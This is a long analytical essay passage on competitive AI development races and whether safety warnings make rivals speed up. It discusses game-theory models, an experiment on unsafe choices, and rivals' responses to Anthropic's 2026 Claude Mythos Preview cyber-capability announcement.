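In the models so far, each team chooses its level of safety once. Real companies can watch each other and adjust, so one may be willing to slow down if it can see that the other has done the same. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a certain point, provided that both are rational and know it. If firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, one that stops can't count on its rival to notice and follow in time. Both may then keep racing forever, which makes disaster certain.

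Even here, more transparency isn't always better. When each firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational, faster news about the other can tempt each to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. That can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once, although even faster news restores it.

A companion paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), deals with hidden models more directly. It assumes that safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the fastest possible AI development. Two firms can race or keep pace with safety research, and each sees the other's progress only after a delay, when a model is deployed. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that its rival can't undo. If safety research moves at half the speed of a firm racing at full speed, six months of undetected racing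 gives a lead worth three months of full-speed work.

The effect of a delay in learning about a rival's progress depends on how likely disaster is. When the risk is low, the firms can't sustain joint restraint, however short the delay. When it is high, they can sustain it whatever the delay. In between, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough, and even then racing remains an equilibrium, so openness doesn't guarantee restraint. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through outside evaluators who work inside the company.

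This supports openness about progress, but the argument applies to only some dangerous capability findings. The firms in this model care about disaster only because it would end their own profits. A hacking tool or advice on building a biological weapon could do great harm to other people while its developer stays in business. The developer's own risk would then be low, and in the model firms race when their own risk is low, however much they know. The model also assumes a steady flow of information about both firms, whereas a single announcement of one firm's breakthrough doesn't show the other that anyone is holding back.

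### People who fall behind

Experimental evidence on these races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play companies developing a technology, and analysed the choices of 338 participants who had played in pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units of the experiment's currency.

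A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose their earnings. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of losing their earnings.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting data, and the data supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more cautious than those facing 60%, and a separate measure of players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group after the first players did not behave as the model had predicted.

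They then explored the data for other patterns using a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe choice. The clearest pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest version of the regression, for a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent chose Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). A simpler version put the odds at about 2.3 times as high (coefficient 0.832). But the coefficient fell to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in a different regression that gave each pair its own baseline, so part of the pattern may reflect differences between pairs.

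The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker, and the paper's title overstates it. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third (coefficient per step of lead −0.296, p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for players' first moves, the coefficient was −0.238 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe were instead somewhat more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.

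The experiment also provides little evidence about disclosure, because Fernández Domingos and Han never varied what the players knew. Everyone could always see the opponent's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. The results show how people act when they know they are behind, which is relevant to the fear that a rival will cut corners after learning that it is behind. They can't show whether the same people would have been more careful without that information. A player who sees nothing may assume the worst, as the US Air Force did about Soviet missiles. To test the effect of disclosure, researchers would have to hide the opponent's progress from some pairs and show it to others.

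## Whether a safety warning makes a rival speed up

In Ding's model, a laboratory decides whether to publish evidence of a danger, and a competitor then decides whether to speed up. The warning helps defenders, but it also gives the competitor reason to suspect that the laboratory is ahead.

### The laboratory and its rival

The laboratory has tested its model and knows whether its research is advanced and whether it has verifiable evidence of a hazard. It can warn only if it has that evidence, so there are no false alarms. A warning proves that the hazard exists without stating how advanced the research is, but advanced projects find hazards more often. In Ding's worked example, a fifth of projects find one. Those projects have a probability q = 0.7 of being advanced, compared with 0.1 for projects that do not find a hazard.

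The rival can keep to its planned schedule or accelerate. It gains nothing by accelerating unless the laboratory is advanced, in which case it gains 10, because it may win a market it would otherwise have lost. It always loses 3 by accelerating, and it loses another 3 if the hazard is real, because rushing makes an accident more likely and the rival would suffer from it too. A rival that has heard nothing puts the chance that the laboratory is advanced at 22% and expects a net loss of 1.4 from accelerating, so it keeps to its schedule.

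After a warning, the rival knows that accelerating will cost 6, so it breaks even if the chance that the laboratory is advanced is 60%. This is the threshold u. In general,

u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L)

where c is the ordinary cost of accelerating, h is the extra cost once the hazard is certain, and v_H and v_L are the gains from accelerating against an advanced laboratory and a less advanced one.

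A warning therefore discourages the rival from accelerating by proving the hazard, but also encourages it by hinting at progress. If q is no higher than u, the discouragement is stronger and warnings never cause pursuit. In the example, q is 0.7 and u is 0.6, so a rival that saw a positive test result from a laboratory picked at random would expect to gain 1 by accelerating.

The laboratory gains b from warning, which includes the benefit to itself of better defences and any outside reward, such as a subsidy. Validating the evidence and removing sensitive details subtracts an amount that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If the rival accelerates, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and a less advanced one loses 1, since it has less of a lead to protect.

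### Why the rival discounts a warning

Advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they lose more from pursuit. If x is the probability of pursuit after a warning and the return is 4, an advanced laboratory warns when its reporting cost is below 4 − 3x, and a less advanced one warns when its reporting cost is below 4 − x.

If the rival never accelerated, both types would warn equally often and 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories. That is above the 60% threshold, so the rival would do better to accelerate. But if it always accelerated, advanced laboratories would warn only when their cost was below 1, while the others would do so up to a cost of 3. Only 44% of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would lose by accelerating. In equilibrium it accelerates just often enough to keep the share at 60%, which leaves it indifferent between its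 two options. The general formula, when q is above u, is

x = b / B, up to a maximum of 1, where B = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u)

K_H is the loss that pursuit causes to an advanced laboratory (3 in the example), and K_L is the loss it causes to a less advanced one (1 in the example). B, the return at which pursuit becomes certain, is 6.6, so a return of 4 gives a 60.61% chance of pursuit.

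At that rate, 18.18% of advanced laboratories with a proven hazard warn, compared with 28.28% of less advanced ones. With a reporting cost of 3, a less advanced laboratory would warn and an advanced one would not, even with the same evidence. The rival should therefore fully believe the warning about the hazard but give less weight to what it suggests about the laboratory's progress, lowering its estimate that the laboratory is advanced from 70% to 60%.

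Ding also solves a version that replaces the rival's random acceleration, which may seem artificial, with a definite cost of accelerating that the laboratory doesn't know. The rival is then more likely to pursue the laboratory the more progress it thinks the laboratory has made, and the main conclusions still hold.

When the return from warning is no higher than K_L, the model has another equilibrium in which no laboratory warns, because each expects its rival to take any warning as proof of an advanced project and speed up. Ding argues that this equilibrium is fragile because less advanced laboratories have less to lose by warning. A rival that heard an unexpected warning should therefore attribute it to one of them and keep to its schedule.

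### When rewards make warnings harmful

In the example, the probability of an accident is 10% for a project with a hazard and 2% for one without, or 3.6% overall. A warning lowers it by 3 percentage points, because defenders take precautions, and an accelerating rival raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce the risk as long as the chance of pursuit is below 75%. The results for different returns are:

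| Return from warning | Part that is outside reward | Chance of pursuit after a warning | Change in accident probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 11.4% | −0.0202 |
| 2.475 | 1.725 | 37.5% | −0.0394 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 60.61% | −0.0244 |
| 4.95 | 4.2 | 75% | 0 |
| 7 | 6.25 | 100% | +0.0767 |

These changes are tiny compared with a risk of 3.6%, partly because few projects lead to a warning (4.24% at a return of 4). Ding chose the numbers for illustration, so the direction of each change matters more than its size.

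Without an outside reward, a laboratory gains from a warning only through a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it. The laboratory in the example would lose 25 in an accident, so precautions that cut the risk by 3 percentage points are worth 0.75 to it. It has to weigh that gain against the reporting cost, the competitive loss from pursuit and the added accident risk if the rival rushes. So it will warn only if it expects defenders to remove more risk than the rival adds. In the model, unrewarded voluntary warnings therefore always lower the expected risk of an accident, even though they cause some pursuit.

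A reward weakens this safeguard because a laboratory may warn to collect it even when the rival's response will do more harm than the defenders' precautions do good. A small reward is still useful because the laboratory ignores the 100 that its rival would lose in an accident, as well as any harm to the public, and so warns less often than it should. The reward that minimises risk in the example is 1.725. Beyond that, the harm from extra pursuit grows faster than the benefit of extra warnings, and above 4.2 having no warnings at all would be safer. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about firms competing to invest first in a risky project. A moderate subsidy for disclosure was best, and policies that promoted disclosure uniformly could backfire, especially under severe competition.

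If a company attracts customers or investors by announcing that its model is dangerously capable, its willingness to warn no longer shows that the warning makes anyone safer. That willingness also doesn't show that the warning makes people safer overall when the precautions protect the company's own users but the rival's haste endangers others.

But rewards can make warnings harmful only if a rival's acceleration adds more risk than defenders remove. If precautions in the example cut the risk by 5 points instead of 3, every warning would be beneficial even if the rival were certain to pursue the capability. Much of the dispute about announcements therefore depends on how much defenders can do with the news, which can't be determined from a model of competition between laboratories.

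The harm from an excessive reward would also be hard to notice. Raising the reward from 1.725 to 3.25 increases pursuit from 37.5% to 60.61% of warnings, but the share of warnings from advanced laboratories stays at 60%. An official who checked only that the warnings were accurate and came from the same mix of laboratories would see nothing wrong. Ding suggests comparing public warnings with confidential records of all evaluations, which companies would have to give to an oversight body or outside evaluator.

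### Adding a confidential channel

A laboratory could instead report to defenders without telling its rival. In this model, such reports would always be safer than public warnings if they never leaked and protected people equally well. The rival would not speed up in response, so laboratories would report more often.

But confidential reports usually reach fewer defenders, so Ding considers a confidential channel that lowers accident risk by 2 points, compared with 3 for the public channel. Laboratories can use either channel, with a reward of 3.25. An advanced laboratory that reports confidentially gives up 0.25 of its return because the precautions are weaker, but avoids the loss of 3 it would suffer if the rival accelerated. It is indifferent between the channels when the chance of pursuit after a public warning is 0.25/3, or 8.33%. If pursuit were any more likely, every advanced laboratory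 would report confidentially, and the rival would have no reason to chase the less advanced ones that still warned in public. Adding the confidential channel therefore lowers the chance of pursuit after a public warning from 60.61% to 8.33%.

About a third of the reports from advanced laboratories move to the confidential channel. Less advanced laboratories still warn only in public, because pursuit does them little harm. Among laboratories with a proven hazard, the share that report it rises from 18.18% to 31.25% for advanced laboratories and from 28.28% to 32.64% for the others. The reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, from 0.0244 to 0.1593 percentage points.

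Ding's formulas also give the results for a confidential channel on its own, and for all these arrangements without a reward. The reductions in accident probability, in percentage points, are:

| Available channels | No outside reward | Reward of 3.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Public only | 0.0202 | 0.0244 |
| Confidential only, two-thirds as protective | 0.0167 | 0.1250 |
| Both of these | 0.0239 | 0.1593 |
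| Confidential only, equally protective | 0.0375 | 0.2000 |

In the column without a reward, public-only disclosure is safer than a weaker confidential channel. Pursuit is only 11.4% there, so secrecy prevents less harm than the loss of a third of the protection causes. At the higher reward, public-only disclosure is safer only if the confidential channel provides less than about a seventh of the public channel's protection. In general, public disclosure is safer if the share of hazards that laboratories report, multiplied by the net reduction in risk per report, is larger for the public channel. This favours public warnings about flaws in software that thousands of organisations must patch themselves, and confidential reports about dangers that a few companies or officials can deal with.

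Under a legal duty to publish every proven hazard, advanced laboratories could no longer stay silent. The rival would know that 70% of warnings came from advanced projects and would accelerate after each one. With the example's numbers, this would raise accident risk by 0.2 percentage points, while a duty to report every hazard through the weaker confidential channel would lower it by 0.4 points. Both figures depend on companies running the same tests as before, but Ding points out that a duty to report may change which tests they run.

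In practice, a developer can use both public and confidential channels for the same finding. Anthropic (2026) publicly announced its concerns about Mythos Preview while giving a group of companies access to it for defensive work. The public announcement alerts rivals, so the model's argument for a confidential channel applies only to findings that the developer doesn't also announce.

### Scores, leaks and further rivals

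The warnings in the model contain no capability scores, but real warnings often do, which leaves a rival with less need to guess how capable the developer's AI is. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of exploiting flaws in real software, while its earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%.

If scores revealed progress completely, the rival in the example would accelerate after every warning from an advanced laboratory and after no others. At a return of 4, only 8.33% of advanced laboratories with a proven hazard would then warn, but 33.33% of other laboratories with one would, because their warnings would no longer risk making the rival accelerate. The total reduction in accident risk would roughly double, to 0.048 percentage points. This result depends on all hazards being equally serious. If advanced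 laboratories find the worst ones, the warnings they withhold would matter more than the extra warnings from other laboratories.

Rivals can also learn of a capability through leaks. Fortune (2026) reported the existence of Mythos in March, before the announcement, after finding a draft blog post about it in an unsecured data store. Rivals therefore learned less from the announcement itself. Leaks also weaken confidential channels. In the example, only advanced laboratories use the confidential channel, so a rival that learned of a report would certainly accelerate. A 20% chance that each report leaked would raise pursuit per public warning from 8.33% to 28.33%, because advanced laboratories would gain less from confidentiality and more of them would warn in public. They would stop using the channel if the leak probability exceeded about 52%.

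The rival's restraint depends partly on its fear of the hazard, which accounts for 3 of the 6 it loses by accelerating after a warning. That fear may be weak. A company may expect strangers to bear most of the harm from a hacking tool, and a hostile state may welcome the tool. Without that loss of 3, the threshold u falls from 0.6 to 0.3. At a return of 4, the rival would then accelerate after every warning, and warnings would raise accident risk by 0.027 percentage points instead of lowering it.

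Ding assumes that, without news, the rival prefers to keep to its planned schedule. Kokotajlo believes AI developers are already going as fast as they can. If that is true of the rival, the proof of danger might even slow it down.

The model has a single rival, while a leading AI developer has several. If two rivals each added 4 points to accident risk by accelerating, a warning that let defenders remove 3 would reduce risk overall only if each rival accelerated less than 37.5% of the time. Each rival might be less eager to accelerate, though, because the two would be competing for the same prize. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that above a critical number of competitors, firms in their model race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related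 result from their model, that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

### News of progress that discourages rivals

Ding also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the laboratory's lead were too large to close, a warning that revealed it would discourage the rival from speeding up. Economists who study patent races have found that rivals can react either way.

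Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, modelled two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. They choose how much effort to put into research, and more effort makes a breakthrough likelier but costs disproportionately more. When both firms can see each other's progress, a firm with no breakthrough works less hard after its rival makes one, while a firm that already has one works harder when its rival draws level. If the patent is worth 1, the cost of effort is half its square and firms don't discount the future, the equations give these efforts:

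| Firm's own breakthroughs | Effort if the rival has none | Effort if the rival has one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| One | 0.38 | 0.67 |

A firm with a breakthrough therefore has to guess how far along its rival is before deciding whether to reveal the breakthrough. Kocourek found that firms reveal a breakthrough immediately only when research is difficult, because the rival is then likely to be behind and to stay behind for a long time. When research is easy, they never reveal it, since the rival will soon catch up and would then work harder. When the difficulty is intermediate, each firm would prefer the other to reveal first. A company that expects its competitors to match a new model within months is closer to the easy case, in which announcing progress hurts the company that announces it.

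*Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models a leading firm that publishes interim results to show its commitment to a project, hoping that its rival will give up. This works when finishing the project is expensive, but when it is cheap the rival will continue regardless, so the leader keeps its results secret. At intermediate costs and with weak competition, the leader may publish promising results but hide its very best ones, which would help the rival too much. Gill cites a survey of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995, of which 60% came out at least six months after the announcement. Some of Microsoft's competitors complained that it announced products it had not yet developed. An AI company might similarly publicise a frightening capability to persuade smaller competitors that they can't keep up.

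Whether a rival gives up also depends on how similar its research is to the leader's. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) models a leader that can announce a pending patent. If the two firms' chances of success are closely linked, the follower concludes that its own research will probably succeed too, and invests. If they are not, the follower learns little about its own prospects, and the fear of infringing the patent can deter it. Consistent with the model, American firms issued more press releases about pending patents in industries where competitors' research appeared less similar. Leading AI developers train similar kinds of models on similar chips, which suggests that their prospects are closely linked, and they rarely have a patent that would stop a competitor from building a model with the same abilities. An announcement is therefore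 more likely to encourage a rival AI developer than to deter it.

The most direct evidence of how companies react comes from drug development. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, used clinical trial records to study how firms responded when a competitor disclosed that it was starting an early trial in the same therapeutic area. They invested less in that area if the competitor was strong, and more if it was weak. If AI companies behaved the same way, a warning from the clear leader would slow its competitors, and one from a company they had underestimated would speed them up. But a successful drug company can often use a patent to exclude competitors, so coming second is worse in drug development than in AI.

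A similar study of AI would need better records, because AI developers don't register their training runs the way drug companies register their trials. Ding adds that researchers would have to distinguish faster work on capabilities from measures that only give defenders more access to existing models.

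## What rivals did after the Claude Mythos Preview announcement

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Every competitor heard this at once, and the dates of OpenAI's releases over the next few months may show signs that it was trying to catch up. But outsiders who know when a model was released still can't see when the company decided to build it.

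### What Anthropic disclosed

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it wasn't selling.

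Rivals could also read how Anthropic ran its tests. Carlini and colleagues described a simple setup in which many copies of the model examined different files of a program, each with a one-paragraph instruction to look for a flaw. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. They also wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for this work, and that the skill had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A competitor could conclude that a better general model, which it was presumably already building, would be enough without special training in hacking.

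Anthropic withheld the model from general release, along with the details of more than 99% of the flaws, because nobody had fixed those flaws yet. For some of them it published a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that lets readers check later that Anthropic already had the details in April. It also kept its training methods secret. Anthropic attributed the model's gains to human research and called the details of the advance research-sensitive, in a passage quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *Claude Mythos #3*. Rivals therefore learned that there was an advance to be found, but not what it was.

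Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations for defensive work. The partners included Google, a rival developer, whose staff could see for themselves what other competitors had to infer. The group did not include OpenAI, which the Council on Foreign Relations described as reportedly about six months behind.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release models with similar abilities in six to 18 months. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), he gave this as the reason for speaking publicly: "The security industry needs to understand that these capabilities may come soon." The article also reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model and planned to release it only to a small set of companies.

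### OpenAI's next eleven weeks

On 14 April, a week after the announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes it as a version of the existing GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests and could analyse compiled programs without their source code. Only vetted defenders could use it. OpenAI released a new general model, GPT-5.5, on 23 April.

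A week later AISI published results for GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

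OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May and launched the full version on 22 June. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the full version scored 85.6% on the CyberGym test, where Mythos Preview had scored 83.1%. Anthropic had by then produced a successor, Mythos 5, which scored 83.8%, as Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* reported. The main results from those months are:

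| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 32-step attack, first results | Mythos Preview, early version: 3 of 10 | GPT-5.5: 2 of 10 |
| 32-step attack, later results | Mythos Preview, newer version: 6 of 10 | GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| CyberGym, April models | Mythos Preview: 83.1% | GPT-5.5: 81.8% |
| CyberGym, June models | Mythos 5: 83.8% | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 85.6% |
| Epoch AI's index, months ahead of trend (90% interval) | Mythos Preview: 7 (3 to 13) | GPT-5.5: 3 (1 to 5) |

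The widely reported near-tie of 3 to 2 is weak evidence that OpenAI had caught up, because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before. But ten attempts are too few to rank two models. If both had a 50% chance of finishing on each attempt, a gap at least as wide as 6 to 3 would appear about a quarter of the time.

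CyberGym has plenty of tasks, but the best models are already close to its maximum score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the highest achievable score at 95% or less in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), because some task descriptions are too vague. A two-point lead on CyberGym therefore means little. Epoch AI instead combined about 15 tests into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, which put OpenAI about four months behind Mythos Preview. If OpenAI had advanced only at the trend's pace from there, it would have matched Mythos Preview in late August. The estimates have wide uncertainty intervals, so this date could easily be off by several months.

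OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. Astra is almost certainly better at hacking than Mythos Preview was, so even the low end of Graham's estimate was about a month too long. This could be because OpenAI accelerated or because Graham underestimated the progress it was already making. If the April report about OpenAI's unreleased model was right, his estimate was probably already too long when he gave it.

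### Google, Chinese laboratories and open-weight models

Google's progress is harder to date. Three days after the announcement, Fortune reported that Anthropic was not the only laboratory whose models had such capabilities, or the only one considering a restricted release. But the Google result in Epoch AI's collection is for Gemini 3 Pro, which came out before Mythos Preview. It completed none of its runs on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of simulated attacks, and neither did Meta's Muse Spark. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% and Mythos 5 completed 36.7%. These scores show how far ahead Anthropic was of some large competitors, but not whether those competitors sped up afterwards.

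IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* estimates that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones. Just Security points out that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, partly through distillation, or training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Distillation requires access to the existing model, and only organisations Anthropic had chosen could use Mythos Preview, apart from a group that got in through one of Anthropic's vendors.

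On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that it passes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model. For a laboratory that catches up by copying other companies' models, the date and terms of this release probably mattered more than anything Anthropic had announced in April.

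Forecasts for open-weight models were similar to those for Chinese ones. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, chief product officer of the security company Corridor, said defenders had about six months before open-weight models caught up. In 2025, AISI had measured the lag at six to ten months. If the same lag applied from 7 April, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between October 2026 and February 2027.

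How soon rivals match Mythos Preview depends on which skill one measures. By June, some open-source models were finding bugs about as well as Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Epoch AI cites the security company AISLE, which reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Epoch AI thinks AI was already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview, and that the model's clear advance was in turning them into working attacks. Reports that open models have "caught up" therefore may not mean that they can also build such attacks.

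The 2025 lag also provides a rough test of the announcement's effect. If an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview's attacks during that October-to-February window, it will have arrived on the 2025 schedule, with no acceleration. An earlier arrival would suggest that something had sped up, though the announcement would be only one possible cause.

### Work that OpenAI had already begun

OpenAI's restricted access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, was two months old when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. CRN's *Anthropic-OpenAI Race Obscures The Real Cybersecurity Breakdown* dates the programme to early February, when OpenAI was promoting an earlier model's ability to find software flaws. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities since 2023. It had also been running Codex Security, a tool that finds and fixes flaws, with selected users for about six months.

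GPT-5.5 was well advanced too. In late March, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* relayed a report that a memo to OpenAI's staff said a model codenamed "Spud" had finished pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a vast body of text. Altman expected to have a "very strong model" within "a few weeks". Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) confirmed that Spud was GPT-5.5, which came out about four weeks after the memo.

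The memo is unusually helpful because it records a rival's plan from before the announcement. The pretraining run was already over, so the announcement can't have caused it. Nor can the announcement have brought the release forward by much, since the release came roughly "a few weeks" after late March, as planned. OpenAI might still have cut a few days of testing, but it had other reasons to hurry. Anthropic had made Claude Opus 4.7 generally available a week before GPT-5.5 came out. Hours before the Mythos announcement, Olson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO* that everything at OpenAI depended on Spud, because Google was taking its consumers and Anthropic was cutting into its business sales.

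OpenAI could have made GPT-5.4-Cyber in response to Mythos. It gave an existing model some additional training, which takes far less time than building a new one, and it had a few weeks to do so if it started when news of Mythos leaked in March. But the Axios report of 7 April implies that OpenAI had already planned a restricted release of some strong cyber model, so it may have changed only the date, name or size of the launch in the following week.

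The best public evidence of faster work on capabilities comes from OpenAI's later cyber models. OpenAI designed the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, but it trained the June version to be more skilful as well. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, the June version scored 39.5%, compared with 25.95% for ordinary GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August, and OpenAI trained it to be better at finding unknown flaws and combining them into attacks. OpenAI was therefore training models directly for these skills within four months of hearing that Anthropic's model had acquired them without special training.

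That is consistent with pursuit, although OpenAI presented the work as help for defenders and may have planned it earlier. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber beat the general GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym but did worse on an internal test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes the worse result to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. If the announcement did push OpenAI into this work, the work improved a product for vetted customers without advancing the frontier very far.

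### Publicity and access

The clearest change was in OpenAI's public relations. heise's *After Anthropic Mythos* presented GPT-5.4-Cyber as OpenAI's response to Anthropic and noted that OpenAI had named no partners. Two days later, OpenAI named Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Oracle and Zscaler. The first three were also launch partners in Anthropic's scheme. A company can put together a list of supporters in days, so this reaction could plausibly have started and finished within a week of the news.

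OpenAI also used the announcement to argue for broader access. Anthropic had confined Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, whereas OpenAI said on 14 April that it was expanding its programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reported in May that OpenAI had released one version of its model to everyone with strict safeguards and another to approved applicants with fewer. If Anthropic's announcement prompted that expansion, the apparent race was partly a competition to equip defenders. Wider access also gives more people a chance to misuse the model, so its effect on safety depends on how well OpenAI vets applicants.

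Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, a charge critics have often made against AI companies that warn about their own products. Platformer's author, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, had that charge in mind when he asked outside experts about Mythos. Stamos told him that Anthropic's defensive project was "a big deal, and really necessary". AISI's tests and Epoch AI's index also support the main claim about attacks. The claim about finding flaws is more open to challenge. In curl, heavily checked software for transferring data over the internet, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

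A rival that believed the announcement was hype would have had less reason to try to match Mythos. But Altman's remark is poor evidence that OpenAI believed this, because a competitor gains by calling a warning hype whether or not it thinks so. Anthropic gained attention but gave up sales. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October that the company had held Mythos back for four months for safety reasons. While the model was off the market, it took few customers from OpenAI or Google, which removed one of the usual reasons for a competitor to rush.

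### Alarm in Beijing

*China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that by August Chinese officials were privately anxious about the model, which China could not get, and feared that the United States could turn it into a weapon. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, made a similar worry public in the journal of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. According to *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), he wrote that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber marked a point at which AI was making the discovery of flaws and the development of malicious software markedly more efficient and easier to weaponise. He saw serious risks to China's critical infrastructure but gave no example of an attack.

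Neither the anxiety nor the article is evidence that China is trying to catch up. A government that fears a foreign hacking tool might pay for one of its own, but it might also patch its networks, tighten its rules for domestic companies or raise the matter in negotiations. The title of Chen's article, about building a security barrier and promoting the orderly development of AI, sounds more like defence and regulation. A new budget line, a call for research proposals, a reallocation of chips or a training run that started ahead of schedule would be evidence of an effort to catch up, but the public accounts of China's alarm include none of these. Their absence is only weak evidence against such an effort, because Chinese ministries and intelligence services would hide most such changes.

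Chen named OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as well as Anthropic's model, although the OpenAI launch in June had caused far less stir. Axios noted the muted reaction in Washington while Anthropic was fighting an order that barred foreign nationals from using its models. A quiet release was evidently enough to bring GPT-5.5-Cyber to the attention of Chinese state security. If Anthropic had said nothing in April and simply put its model on sale in June, Beijing would probably still have become alarmed, only about two months later.

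### Were rivals already going as fast as they could?

Kokotajlo thinks rivals race about as hard as they can, whatever anyone announces. The months before April fit that view fairly well, because models' hacking capabilities were already improving at an accelerating rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the faster trend, and OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-5.5 before Anthropic's announcement.

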